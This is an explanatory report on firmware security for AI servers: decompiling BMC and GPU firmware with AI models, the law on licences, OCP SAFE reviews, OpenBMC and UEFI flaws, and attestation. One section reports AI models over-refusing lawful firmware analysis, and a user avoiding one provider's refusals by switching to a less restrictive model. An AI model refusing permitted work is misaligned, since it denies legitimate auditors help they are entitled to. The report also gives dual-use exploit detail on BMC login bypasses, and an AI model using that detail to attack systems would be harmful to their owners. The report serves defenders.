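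Models might also help to find undocumented behaviour. An instruction for an Intel or AMD CPU can be up to 15 bytes long, and Domas calculates in *Breaking The x86 ISA* that this allows about 2^120 combinations, or 1.3 × 10^36. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take around 4 × 10^19 years. Any search therefore has to pick which ones to try, and a model that has read the manuals could suggest where they have gaps.

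The closest experiment is Faraday's work on the vape chip, where ordinary code had to check the models' proposals. For flaws in silicon, the chip itself can serve as the check, because a model could propose test cases and a tool like InstrSem could run them on the real processor.

Checking workarounds is probably the easiest place to start, because it needs mostly documents and firmware that an owner can obtain. A model given ASPEED's programming guide and a decompiled BMC image could list every risky feature that is on at power-up and look for the code that disables each one. It could repeat this for each new firmware version, which would have been useful at Cloudflare, where the versions differed. A test on a real server, like IBM's, could then confirm the answer.

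## What licences and law allow a customer to inspect

A server owner who can download and open a firmware file may still lack permission to decompile it. Both copyright law and the file's licence, which is a contract, limit what the customer may do with it. In the United States, a customer can win on copyright and still be liable for breaching the licence. In the European Union, some licence restrictions have no legal effect.

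### What the licences forbid

One AI server can come with several NVIDIA licences. Under NVIDIA's general driver licence, from November 2023, customers "may not reverse engineer, decompile, or disassemble" the parts supplied as binaries, or try to obtain their source code in any other way. The CUDA licence, NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), which also covers the display driver, has a similar ban. So do the licence for enterprise products, including NVIDIA's confidential computing software (NVIDIA, 2026), and NVIDIA's 2021 licence for ConnectX and BlueField firmware.

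Server makers use much the same language. Under Supermicro's *End User License Agreement (EULA)*, customers also may not "otherwise reduce the Software to a human readable form", which could cover a language model's summary of the code as well as a decompiler's output. This agreement accompanies Supermicro's management software. A particular BMC update may come with different terms, which an owner would need to check.

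| Licence | Reverse engineering | Publishing results | Who may work with the software | Exception where the law requires one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA driver | Banned for binaries | No specific ban | Employees and contractors, from the customer's secure network | None |
| CUDA | Banned | No specific ban | Employees and contractors, from the customer's secure network | None |
| NVIDIA enterprise products | Banned for binaries | Benchmark, regression and performance data need permission | Employees and contractors, from the customer's own or leased infrastructure | None |
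| ConnectX and BlueField firmware | Banned | Benchmark, regression and performance data banned | The customer, its subsidiaries' employees and the makers of its products | None |
| Supermicro | Banned | No specific ban | The customer, with no copies for others except alongside Supermicro products | None |

Dell's *End User License Agreement* also bans decompilation, and forbids customers to "upload, post or transmit" the software. Other companies need Dell's consent to use it unless they belong to a permitted group. The licence covers compiled software preinstalled on Dell hardware, as well as updates, and *EULA Translations* lists servers among the products covered. AMI's firmware usually reaches an operator through a server maker. For downloads from its own site, AMI refers users to the licence that comes with the file.

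The licences for NVIDIA's driver and network cards forbid translating firmware into "any other architecture or language". NVIDIA may have written this with rival hardware in mind, but the clause could also bar an auditor from decompiling the firmware, because a decompiler translates machine code into C.

CUDA users also may not decompile the GPU code that NVIDIA's compiler makes from their own programs in order to run it on other companies' chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* links this rule to compatibility projects such as ZLUDA. The enterprise licence bans decompiling the code for any purpose. Read literally, this would stop a laboratory from disassembling its own model's GPU code to check the closed compiler's work, even though NVIDIA includes a disassembler with CUDA.

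Other kinds of inspection seem to be allowed. The driver licence lets customers modify the parts that NVIDIA supplies as source code. Yan and colleagues modified one such part, the open kernel driver, to record the closed driver's commands without decompiling anything or recovering source code.

A customer that breaks the driver licence loses it automatically and must stop using the driver and destroy its copies, which would make its GPUs useless. NVIDIA's liability under the same licence can't exceed five dollars. Under the CUDA licence, NVIDIA normally gives customers 30 days to correct a breach, but it can end the licence immediately if they violate its intellectual property rights. The enterprise licence limits damages, but the limit doesn't apply to customers who break the restrictions on use.

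Outsiders have published work on the GSP and ConnectX firmware, and there appears to be no public lawsuit over it, so the practical risk may be lower than the licence wording suggests. But a laboratory that depends on NVIDIA for its next GPUs has more to lose than an independent researcher.

### Open-source parts and legal exceptions

A BMC update also contains open-source software, which the maker can't restrict with its own licence. Thomas-Krenn's *GPL Notes for IPMI Firmware Images* links to source code for parts of the AMI and ATEN firmware in Supermicro's boards. The GNU General Public License (GPL) requires makers to provide this code, and an owner can audit it.

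A related licence, the LGPL, covers many common libraries. Under version 2.1, a company that ships a closed program combined with such a library must let customers reverse engineer the program to debug their own changes to the library. Supermicro accepts that LGPL terms apply to some components. An owner may therefore have a narrow right to decompile some of the closed programs in an image, depending on which library each one uses and how. That right wouldn't cover a general search for flaws.

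Older NVIDIA licences contained an exception to the ban on reverse engineering that the current ones lack. One tool's licence banned it "except to the extent applicable laws specifically require" otherwise, and NVIDIA (2024) used similar words in terms for a cloud provider's customers. Leaving the exception out doesn't cancel anyone's legal rights, and the driver and CUDA licences both provide for a court to narrow a term it finds unenforceable. But a customer who reads only the licence would not learn that such rights might exist.

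### United States: fair use and circumvention

Decompiling a program involves copying and adapting it, which normally requires the copyright holder's permission. US law makes an exception for fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. Several appeals court rulings favour firmware auditors:

- In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a games company had disassembled Sega's programs to make compatible games. The court called this fair use because the company had a legitimate reason and no other way to reach the unprotected ideas in the code.
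- In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), a company had repeatedly copied the PlayStation's firmware and run it in an emulator while developing a rival product. The court again found fair use.
- In *Apple v. Corellium* (2023), a company sold virtual iPhones for security research. The court accepted its copying of Apple's operating system as fair use but sent other claims back to the lower court.

A laboratory that decompiles a BMC update to look for flaws should have a good case under these rulings, because it doesn't compete with the vendor and usually has no other way to read the code.

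Encryption raises a separate problem because Section 1201 of the Copyright Act forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. This rule probably doesn't apply to the firmware images that Moore opened without keys. A signature doesn't trigger the rule either, because a signature controls what a device will run, not who can read the file.

Decrypting SonicWall's firewall image is more likely to count as circumvention, even though the key was in SonicWall's own software. In *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2000), a case about DVDs, a New York court rejected the argument that weak encryption falls outside the rule against circumvention.

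Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions from Section 1201. The current set, which runs from October 2024 to October 2027, includes one for good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer whose owner or operator agrees. Researchers must work in a setting designed to avoid harm to the public, and must use what they learn mainly to improve security and not in a way that helps people infringe copyright.

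The exemption covers circumvention "on" a device that runs the program. This wording fits work on the server itself better than decrypting a downloaded update on a separate workstation. The exemption also doesn't let researchers distribute decryption tools, which Section 1201 restricts separately. Publishing a decryption method, as Bishop Fox did, therefore raises more legal questions than decryption alone.

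Section 1201 also has permanent exceptions, including one for security testing with the permission of the computer's owner. That exception is narrower than the temporary exemption. It depends partly on whether the tester used the results only to protect the owner or shared them directly with the developer, so the temporary exemption better suits testers who want to publish.

### United States: when the contract forbids it

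Neither fair use nor the exemption protects a customer from a claim for breach of contract. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that banned reverse engineering, even though copyright law might have allowed the reverse engineering. In *Davidson v. Jung* (2005), another court enforced a similar ban against programmers who had built a free replacement for a company's online game service. They had accepted the ban when they installed the games.

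Not every judge agrees. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), an appeals court held that federal copyright law overrode a Louisiana statute that let software sellers ban decompilation. A dissenting judge in *Bowers* argued that a standard licence that buyers can't negotiate should not be able to remove fair use. None of these rulings binds the federal courts in Santa Clara County, California, where NVIDIA and Supermicro require customers to bring most disputes. A laboratory can't be sure how a court there would decide, but assuming that the ban has no effect would be risky.

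Supermicro also states that its software contains trade secrets. This adds little legal protection if the laboratory obtained the file lawfully, because US federal law does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a trade secret. The contract could still matter, because a vendor would argue that the customer had agreed not to inspect the software.

### European Union: observation, interoperability and errors

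The EU's Software Directive (1991, current version 2009) gives lawful users several rights, each with different conditions.

| Right | What the user may do | Main condition | Can a licence remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Study and test how the program works while running it | The user already has the right to run it that way | No |
| Interoperability | Decompile the parts needed to make another program work with this one | The information is not readily available elsewhere | No |
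| Error correction | Copy and adapt the program to correct errors | The work is necessary to use the program as intended | A licence can regulate it but not ban it completely |

The right to observe a program covers much of what an auditor does with a running device, such as sending it requests and recording its responses, but doesn't explicitly include decompilation. The interoperability right includes decompilation, though a customer may use the results only for interoperability, so it doesn't fit a search for security flaws.

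In October 2021, the EU's Court of Justice made the error-correction right more useful by ruling that a lawful purchaser may decompile all or part of a program to correct errors that affect how it works, without meeting the conditions that apply to decompiling for interoperability. Top System, a Belgian software company, had written applications for the Belgian federal government's recruitment office. It sued after the office decompiled part of the software to switch off a function that was causing problems.

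The judgment has limits that matter for an audit:

- The decompilation must be necessary, which it isn't if the customer can lawfully get the source code.
- A contract may set out how corrections happen, for instance by making the vendor responsible for them.
- The customer may not use the decompiled code for anything except correcting the errors.

The court described an error as a defect that makes a program malfunction. A login that accepts users without a password should qualify. It is less clear whether a customer may decompile an apparently working program to look for such a defect. A customer who already has evidence of a fault, such as a vendor's one-sentence vulnerability notice, is in a stronger position than one who has none.

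Signed firmware adds a difficulty that didn't arise in *Top System*. The Belgian office could change its software and run the result, but BMCs from most large makers reject an altered image. A vendor could argue that decompilation wasn't necessary to correct an error, because the customer couldn't install the correction. The customer could reply that it needed to find the faulty function in order to disable it in the settings or block access to it.

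The EU Software Directive requires member states to act against people who distribute tools whose only intended purpose is to bypass a program's protection without authorisation, or who hold such tools for commercial purposes. It does not ban the bypassing itself, such as breaking encryption to read the code, though national law may add restrictions.

### The same conduct in both systems

A dispute between the American company SAS Institute and the British company World Programming shows how much the two systems can differ. World Programming bought copies of SAS's statistics software, studied how it behaved, and wrote a program that could run the same scripts. It had no access to SAS's source code.

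In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a licence can't stop a lawful user from running a program to study how it works. The English courts then found for World Programming, which SAS had sued. SAS also sued in North Carolina. In 2017 a US appeals court upheld a ruling that World Programming had broken the licence, including its ban on reverse engineering, and left in place a $79 million award.

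World Programming was a competitor, so a laboratory that only looks for flaws would probably not face damages on that scale. But the case shows that a right under EU law doesn't necessarily protect a European customer in an American court. NVIDIA's licences specify Delaware law, and Supermicro's specifies California law.

### One BMC update from download to publication

Suppose a laboratory owns a server and wants to check its latest BMC update. It downloads the file, unpacks it, decompiles the maker's programs, sends the code to an outside AI provider, and publishes a flaw. Moore did much the same on a larger scale. Each step raises its own question:

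| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Did someone accept a licence for the laboratory? | Did it, and does the laboratory count as a lawful user? |
| Unpack | Does the file have encryption, and if so, does the research exemption apply? | Does the laboratory also plan to share a decryption tool? |
| Decompile | Fair use is likely, but does the contract forbid it? | Is this necessary to correct an error? |
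| Send to an AI provider | Does the contract allow outsiders to receive the code? | Does the provider only help with the permitted purpose? |
| Publish | Does the report include the vendor's code or data that the contract protects? | Does publication go beyond correcting the error? |

The vendor's contract claim depends on the download. An employee who clicks "accept" usually binds the company. The laboratory should save a copy of the terms, since vendors revise them and the version that applied may later be hard to find.

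In the United States, decompilation carries most of the contract risk. In the EU, whether it is allowed depends more on its purpose, so the laboratory should record why it began decompiling. A note that the baseboard management controller (BMC) accepted a request it should have refused would be better evidence that the purpose was error correction than a general plan to test a new AI tool.

The fourth step is the least settled, and no court appears to have ruled on it. The driver and CUDA licences let contractors work from the customer's "secure network", but an AI provider runs its models on its own computers. Dell's ban on uploading the software is even more restrictive. A vendor might accept that a hosted model is another tool, like a rented server, but the laboratory would be safer with written permission.

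If the AI provider keeps the code, lets its staff read it or trains on it, the laboratory will find it harder to argue that the copying served only the audit. A business contract can usually rule out training and limit how long the provider keeps data.

The exception for text and data mining in EU law might also help. It lets people copy lawfully accessible works, including programs, for automated analysis unless the rights holder has reserved that use. Lawmakers were not thinking of decompiled firmware, and it is uncertain whether the exception would cover it.

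A laboratory can avoid much of this by running a downloadable model on its own machines, so the code never leaves, but it may find fewer flaws that way. In the Windows tests, models from DeepSeek and other companies that usually release their weights found far fewer than GPT-6 Sol.

Copyright does not stop the laboratory from publishing a description of a flaw in its own words, because it protects the vendor's code and not facts about how the code works. Publishing long extracts from the decompiled program is riskier. NVIDIA's enterprise and network card licences also ban publishing performance data. These bans don't clearly cover security flaws, but a report that an update makes a card drop traffic might count as "regression" data.

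Courts may also refuse to enforce a ban on publication. In 2003 a New York court stopped the software company Network Associates from using a clause forbidding customers to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. The court considered the wording deceptive, so the ruling doesn't invalidate every such clause.

In the EU, the limit in *Top System* on using decompiled code could make it harder to publish a flaw found that way. A laboratory could reduce this risk by reproducing the flaw on its own server and basing the report on what it observed, since the right to study a running program is separate from the right to decompile it. Reproducing the flaw would also provide better evidence that it is real.

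National rules differ too. Belgium has protected good-faith researchers from prosecution since 2023, but only if they report flaws promptly and don't publish without the national cybersecurity centre's consent.

### Owners, renters and negotiated access

A laboratory that rents its servers can't start inspecting the BMC firmware, because the cloud provider doesn't hand it over. Fair use and the EU's user rights can excuse what someone does with a copy, but they don't oblige anyone to supply one.

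A customer who rents a whole server might be able to extract its BMC firmware, for example through the hardware bridges in older ASPEED chips. But the controller belongs to the provider, and reading its memory without permission could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under that law, but the provider could still sue or close the account. The exemption for security research also would not apply without permission from the server's owner or operator.

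Renters receive some closed files, because they often install the GPU driver in their own virtual machine and the driver package includes the main GSP firmware. But NVIDIA's terms for customers of STACKIT, a German cloud provider, forbid copying the software for use outside the authorised service. That could prevent a renter from moving a file to its own workstation for analysis. NVIDIA also requires enterprise customers to bind their users to terms at least as protective as NVIDIA's.

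For everything else, a renter has to rely on the provider's answers and the rental contract. The renter could ask which BMC firmware the provider uses, who has analysed it, and how soon the provider installs fixes.

A very large buyer may be able to negotiate permission before it signs, but a clause allowing security testing would have no effect in an ordinary purchase order. NVIDIA's driver and CUDA licences override any conflicting terms in a purchase order, and Supermicro accepts changes only in a written amendment signed by one of its officers. HPE recognises that a separate agreement can replace its standard licence, so a buyer could put such terms there.

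A useful agreement would allow decompilation for security work, name the AI providers and contractors who may receive the code, and let the customer publish details of a flaw after a fixed period. It would also prevent the vendor from ending the licence over permitted work. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts new duties on manufacturers, but it doesn't give customers these permissions.

Some buyers may instead negotiate access to the source code, for themselves or for an independent reviewer. That removes the need to decompile, but source access usually comes with a confidentiality agreement. Under NVIDIA's enterprise licence, for instance, a recipient must protect confidential information for five years and can face unlimited damages for disclosing it. A laboratory that has read the source may therefore be less free to publish a flaw than one that found the same flaw by testing its own server.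 In the EU, it would also be unable to argue that decompilation is necessary.

### What AI providers allow

An AI model may refuse work that both the vendor and the law allow, and the public version of GPT-6 Astra often did so in the SRE-Bench tests. A model can't easily verify whether the person asking owns the server, and an attacker could make the same request.

Providers' written rules are usually less strict than these refusals suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid using their models to attack systems without authorisation, but neither has a general ban on analysing binaries. Automatic filters may still block a legitimate request, because decompiled login code looks the same whoever sends it.

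Both companies have set up programmes for defenders they have checked:

- OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Users verify their identity to get fewer refusals. In April it offered some of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for defensive work that includes analysing compiled programs without source code.
- Anthropic opened a Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 for professionals whose work its filters would otherwise block. Access to Mythos came through Project Glasswing instead.

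A laboratory could pass all of an AI company's identity checks and still break Supermicro's licence by decompiling an update, because the AI company's approval doesn't include the firmware vendor's permission. Likewise, a vendor's written consent won't necessarily change how a model's filters respond.

Some users choose another model. Bustamante (2026), in *Reverse-engineering Claude's CLI with Kimi K3 and Ghidra*, used Kimi K3 to examine Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after hearing that Kimi was "far less restrictive" than Claude Fable. The work took about an hour and revealed two medium-severity flaws and several minor ones. Kimi also wrote the post, whose subtitle claims that Fable would never have done this. But the post doesn't describe any attempt to use Fable, so it is weak evidence of what Fable refuses.

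Bustamante's work shows how easily a person can get around one provider's refusals. Bustamante used a copy installed on the author's own machine and didn't release a modified version, but someone with worse intentions could have used the same method. Refusals may therefore hinder law-abiding auditors more than attackers, although they still keep the strongest models from some attackers.

### Leaked source code

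Attackers can sometimes use leaked source code instead of decompiling firmware. In August 2021 the ransomware gang RansomExx broke into Gigabyte, a server maker that uses AMI's MegaRAC firmware, and stole confidential files. Moore includes the resulting leak of MegaRAC's source code in a timeline of BMC research because Eclypsium later analysed the code. According to press reports, that analysis led Eclypsium to the login bypass it disclosed in 2023, the predecessor of CVE-2024-54085.

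NVIDIA had a similar breach in February 2022. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data. It published some of the data, including source code and two certificates for signing Windows software. Criminals soon used the certificates to make malware look like genuine NVIDIA software. The group also demanded that NVIDIA make its drivers open source. NVIDIA released its open kernel modules in May 2022, but a project of that size probably began long before the theft.

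Both leaks let criminals read the original names and comments and search the code with ordinary source-code tools, which paying customers couldn't do. The files are old, but vendors reuse firmware code for years, so old source can still help somebody understand a new binary.

A customer can't safely use stolen firmware code. US trade secret law can apply to anyone who acquires a secret knowing that someone else stole it, and the EU's decompilation rights belong only to lawful users. Security companies sometimes accept this risk so they can find flaws before attackers do, as Eclypsium did with AMI's code. Most server owners would need legal advice before opening such files.

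An attacker with the stolen files has no licence to respect and can also analyse them with a downloadable model, where no provider can refuse the request. Bans on reverse engineering may still protect vendors from competitors, who have money to lose in a lawsuit. The bans do very little to stop attackers, and they discourage some customers who would otherwise find and report the same flaws.

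## Source review, open firmware and attestation

Customers can learn something about firmware without decompiling it. A vendor can let outside reviewers read its source code or search that code with an AI model, and some firmware is based on publicly readable code. Cryptographic proof can show which firmware a device is running, and network rules can limit who can attack it.

### Source reviews through OCP SAFE

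Large data centre operators have long wanted independent security audits of the components they buy, but according to Microsoft, the results usually reached only individual operators. In 2023, Microsoft and Google set up a shared programme called Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE) with the Open Compute Project (OCP). Data centre companies and their suppliers develop common hardware designs through OCP.

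The programme covers most of the parts in an AI server. The Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* mentions CPUs, GPUs, network controllers, accelerators and storage devices, along with their firmware and microcode. A review has five steps:

1. The vendor hires a security company from OCP's approved list and gives it the source code.
2. They write a threat model, which sets out what the device has to protect and from whom. This decides what the review concentrates on.
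3. The reviewer looks for flaws and reports them to the vendor, which can fix them before anything becomes public.
4. The reviewer signs a Short Form Report on one firmware version, and OCP publishes it.
5. When the vendor releases a new version, the reviewer can examine only the changes.

Reviewers who have the source can catch mistakes that decompiled code hides. In the overheated-sensor example, they would see the comment that contradicts the code.

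Customers see much less than the reviewer does:

| In the public Short Form Report | Not in it |
|---|---|
| The product and firmware version | The source code |
| A hash of the reviewed firmware | The full technical report |
| The reviewer, the date and the scope | Flaws the vendor fixed before that version |
| Flaws that remain unfixed, with severity scores | How the reviewer tested each part |

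The missing list of fixed flaws matters because customers could use it to judge the rest of the code. If a short review found 20 serious flaws, there are probably more, and customers have less reason for confidence than if it had found only one. The public report could look the same in either case.

NCC Group, a security company that carries out these reviews, writes that a report only gives assurance that a standardised review took place, and that nobody passes or fails one. The vendor pays the reviewer, which could discourage harsh findings. The Open Compute Project (OCP) therefore assesses reviewers before approving them, and its framework document warns that inconsistent reviews or a conflict of interest would reduce the value of the reports.

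The Open Compute Project (OCP) lists reviewed devices and their reports on its Marketplace. The programme is open to GPUs in general, but a customer still has to check whether a report exists for the exact model and version in the server. If there isn't one, a large buyer could make a report a condition of the purchase.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, so they could look for flaws in their own software. The launch partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access.

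A vendor can use a model such as GPT-6 Sol far more effectively than its customers can. GPT-6 Sol found far fewer Windows flaws when it lacked function names, and a vendor has all the names, along with the comments, the design documents and a working build. Its engineers can often recompile the code with AddressSanitizer to confirm memory errors, and they can install a fix without waiting for anyone.

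Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Moore's study of BMC firmware used 38 billion tokens, which gives a rough idea of what that buys. At Mythos Preview's prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, the same number of tokens would cost:

```
input     37.84 billion × $25 per million   ≈ $946,000
output     0.16 billion × $125 per million  ≈  $20,000
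total                                       ≈ $966,000
```

The credits would therefore pay for about 100 such studies, or roughly two for each participating organisation. The real number could be much higher, because AI companies usually charge less for text that a model rereads, and nearly all of Moore's input was reread text.

Anthropic promised to share what it learned and reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software, but it did not break the total down by vendor. A customer can't tell whether NVIDIA searched its GPU firmware, its network card firmware or only the CUDA libraries, or how many flaws remain. NVIDIA has published fixes for its network cards since April, but the descriptions don't indicate whether an AI model found the flaws.

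AMI, Supermicro, Dell and HPE, whose BMC flaws make up much of the public record, were not among the named launch partners, though some of them may be among the other 40. Customers could ask each supplier whether it has searched its firmware with a current model, which components it covered and what share of the confirmed flaws it has fixed. A supplier can answer these questions without revealing any code.

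### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, including servers and their components. It became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are using. They must send an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also tell affected users. These duties apply to products already on sale, so they cover servers bought years ago.

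The main rules start on 11 December 2027. From then on, a new product may not go on sale with known exploitable flaws. The manufacturer must test it regularly, provide free security updates (normally for at least five years), and describe each flaw publicly once a fix is available. If the manufacturer finds a flaw in an open-source component, it must inform the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written.

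Manufacturers must also keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in their product. With such a list, owners of the NetApp appliances that contained AMI's firmware could have learned it was there. But the law only requires manufacturers to show the list to authorities who ask for it, not to customers.

Most manufacturers may assess their own compliance. Makers of products listed as "important", which include network interfaces and boot managers, need an outside assessment unless they fully apply approved European standards. Even after an outside assessment, the customer receives a declaration that the product complies, but not the assessor's findings.

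The act may help server owners most by speeding up fixes. The fix for AMI's Redfish flaw had to pass through companies that each had their own timetable. Under the act, each maker is responsible for the components in its own products and cannot wait indefinitely for another company to act. Long delays are still possible, though, because the act doesn't set a deadline in days for fixes.

### OpenBMC and the companies that build on it

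OpenBMC is a version of Linux for baseboard management controllers. Facebook released an early version in 2015, and the Linux Foundation has hosted the project since 2018. Separate programs handle IPMI, Redfish, sensors and power, so a manufacturer can replace one and keep the rest.

Moore says that Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA, H3C and the largest cloud companies all build on it, and that it "appears to be the future". IBM uses it in its Power servers.

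Manufacturers customise OpenBMC before they ship it. Most of the code is licensed under Apache 2.0, which lets a company sell a modified version without publishing its changes. A customer can therefore read all the public code and still receive a closed image. The public code does make that image easier to analyse. An analyst can compile the public code, match its functions against those in the image, and concentrate on the rest, which is mostly the manufacturer's own work.

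If anyone can read the code, flaws should be easier to find. OpenBMC's record shows that they can still go unnoticed for years:

| Flaw | Faulty part | Who could use it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-39296 | IPMI login | Anyone who could reach the BMC | Full control |
| Two flaws disclosed in September 2026 | IPMI login and sessions | For the login flaw, anyone who could reach the BMC | Access without a password, or higher privileges |
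| CVE-2026-7868 | Web interface of IBM's version | A user with read-only access | Administrator rights |
| CVE-2026-7254 | Web interface of IBM's version | Anyone who could reach the BMC | The interface stops responding |
| CVE-2026-18849 | Update process of IBM's version | An administrator, under certain conditions | Running code on the BMC |

Google's researchers found the 2021 OpenBMC flaw, which received the maximum severity score of 10.0. According to Vulners' *CVE-2021-39296*, specially made IPMI messages let an attacker skip the login and take over the system. OpenBMC's developers fixed the flaw with five code changes.

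Five years later, Moore's AI-assisted study of firmware from 40 vendors found more flaws in the same protocol's login. One meant that OpenBMC could check the client's proof of its password against a default value instead of the account's real password. The other let a client repeat an early login step on an open session and attach that session to a different account. Moore's company, runZero, rated the flaws critical when it published the details.

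A login bypass with the highest possible severity score should have prompted a review of all the login code. Either nobody reviewed it thoroughly, or the people who did missed the remaining errors. Outsiders can review public source code, but somebody still has to do the work. AI models greatly reduce the effort required, and they can read OpenBMC's original source with its names and comments intact.

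Some weaknesses were design decisions that anyone reading the source code could have seen. OpenBMC encrypts its IPMI passwords but stores the file it derives the key from beside them, so anyone who copies both can recover every password on that controller. It also treats commands from the host's internal IPMI channel as coming from an administrator, so anyone with full control of the host can create a BMC account without knowing a password. OpenBMC has a filter that limits these commands, but the manufacturer or operator has to turn it on.

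### Getting an OpenBMC fix to the server

Under OpenBMC's guidelines, developers should prepare fixes for serious flaws in private. Once everyone involved agrees, they publish the advisory, the CVE entry and the discussion of the code together. Attackers can then read exactly what was wrong, while manufacturers that did not take part in the private work are only starting on their own updates.

The 2021 fix took a long time to reach some customers. Intel included OpenBMC in firmware for several of its server products and published its advisory on the flaw in February 2023, about 17 months after the flaw became public. Customers with those servers could read the corrected source code throughout that time, but they could not install it if the BMC accepted only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

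IBM's customers also depend on IBM's version numbers. According to IBM's *Security Bulletin* on CVE-2026-7254, version FW1110.20 stops attackers from disabling the web interface. But its *Security Bulletin* on CVE-2026-7868 lists the same version as vulnerable to the flaw that turns read-only users into administrators, and recommends FW1110.30. According to Lutra Security's *IBM OpenBMC Code Execution* (2026), the update flaw affects an older branch of the firmware in versions up to FW1060.80.

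The short descriptions of these three flaws don't show whether the mistakes are in the shared code or in IBM's changes. Because OpenBMC's source is public, owners of other manufacturers' servers or an AI model can search it for the same mistakes, whereas with a closed product the owners would have to wait for an announcement. A clean result doesn't cover the manufacturer's own additions.

Open firmware is most valuable to an operator that controls the signing keys. Some of the largest cloud companies specify their own servers and can fix a flaw in OpenBMC, sign the new version and install it the same day. A laboratory that buys standard servers can read the code but cannot install a modified version, unless it negotiates for a board that accepts its own keys.

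### The TianoCore flaw of October 2026

Boot firmware tends to start from open-source code. Most servers' boot firmware follows the UEFI standard, and the TianoCore project maintains EDK II, an open-source implementation of it. Server makers and specialist firmware companies add their own code and ship the result as a closed image.

In late October 2026, researchers disclosed CVE-2026-97631, a buffer overflow in EDK II. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) repeats an Ars Technica report that gives the flaw a severity of 9.5 out of 10 and describes the code as part of the boot firmware of most server vendors. Project Mu, Microsoft's hardened version of EDK II, also has the flaw.

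An attacker could use a UEFI flaw to run code before the operating system starts, when security software on the host is not yet running, and interfere with whatever loads next. Harper (2026) explains in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* that the flaw only matters on computers with certain network boot settings. The attacker also has only a few moments to act during startup and must adapt the attack to the particular hardware.

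Harper reassures home users on these grounds. The reassurance applies less to AI data centres, because starting servers over the network, as Meta does, is a convenient way to install the same software on thousands of machines. Operators that don't need network boot can switch it off, which should remove this route until they can install a fix.

Quarkslab had already published nine flaws in the project's network code in January 2024, under the name PixieFail. As with OpenBMC, publicity about one set of flaws in open code did not lead reviewers to find all the others.

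Patches for some systems were ready when Harper wrote, and others were on the way. TianoCore can fix EDK II once for everybody, but each firmware company and server maker has to add the fix to its own image. A customer can't tell from EDK II's version history whether a particular server's image includes the fix.

Binary analysis can help here, and it is easier than searching for an unknown flaw because the analyst has the source of both the faulty function and the corrected one. An AI model or an ordinary comparison tool can look for the compiled form of each in the server's boot firmware. If it finds the faulty version, the server is probably vulnerable when network boot is on. If it finds neither, the maker may have left the function out or changed it too much for the tool to recognise.

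### How a GPU proves which firmware it runs

An infected controller can report a false version number, as HPE controllers infected with the iLOBleed implant did. Attestation is meant to prevent this. Before the main firmware runs, code that it can't change computes a hash of the firmware, called a measurement. Changing even one bit of the firmware changes the measurement.

An H100 in confidential computing mode proves its state to a customer in roughly this way:

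1. As the GPU starts, its security processors check each piece of firmware and record the measurements.
2. The customer's software, known as the verifier, sends the GPU a random number.
3. The GPU returns a report containing the measurements and the random number. It signs the report with a private key that is unique to that chip.
4. The verifier uses NVIDIA's certificates to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU and that NVIDIA has not revoked it.
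5. It checks the signature and the random number. An old report would contain a different number, so an attacker can't record a good report and send it again later.
6. It compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA has signed for that version of the driver and the card's firmware.
7. If everything matches, the customer can release the key that decrypts the model weights.

A baseboard management controller (BMC) can attest to its own firmware if it has a security chip, or a protected area of its processor, that measures the firmware before it starts. Without that hardware, the customer has to rely on the firmware's own report about itself. A BMC with this hardware can also collect signed measurements from GPUs and network cards and pass them to the operator. A compromised BMC can withhold those measurements but can't forge them, because it doesn't have the other devices' keys.

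### Why a match does not mean the firmware is sound

The verifier compares two hashes:

```
reference value = hash(firmware the vendor released)
measurement     = hash(firmware the device loaded)
```

They match when the two files are identical. What the code does never enters the calculation. If the vendor released firmware with a login bypass, every server that runs it has the correct measurement and the same login bypass. The cases in earlier sections show which attacks a verifier would notice:

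| What happened | Would the verifier notice? |
|---|---|
| An attacker replaced the firmware, as with iLOBleed | Yes, if the measurement covers the altered part |
| An attacker reinstalled an old, genuine version | Only if the verifier rejects old versions |
| An attacker used AMI's Redfish login bypass | No, because the firmware is genuine |
| An attacker used the TianoCore overflow during startup | Probably not, because the firmware on the chip is unchanged |
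| An attacker planted a file through a Supermicro backup | Only if the measurement includes the BMC's settings |
| GPUThor flipped bits in GPU memory | No, because the firmware is unchanged |

A measurement can cover less than a customer expects. When Ivanov ran a modified kernel on a Supermicro board with a root of trust, the hardware had verified only the bootloader. A measurement of only the bootloader would match the expected value on that board, despite the modified kernel. A customer should ask which files each measurement includes and whether it covers settings.

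The proof also depends on the signing keys staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that records traffic between a server's CPU and its memory using equipment that costs less than $1,000. They extracted keys that let them forge attestation reports for Intel CPUs, and showed that this could also undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on a trustworthy virtual machine on the CPU. The attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out most attackers but not a dishonest data centre operator, whom confidential computing is supposed to guard against.

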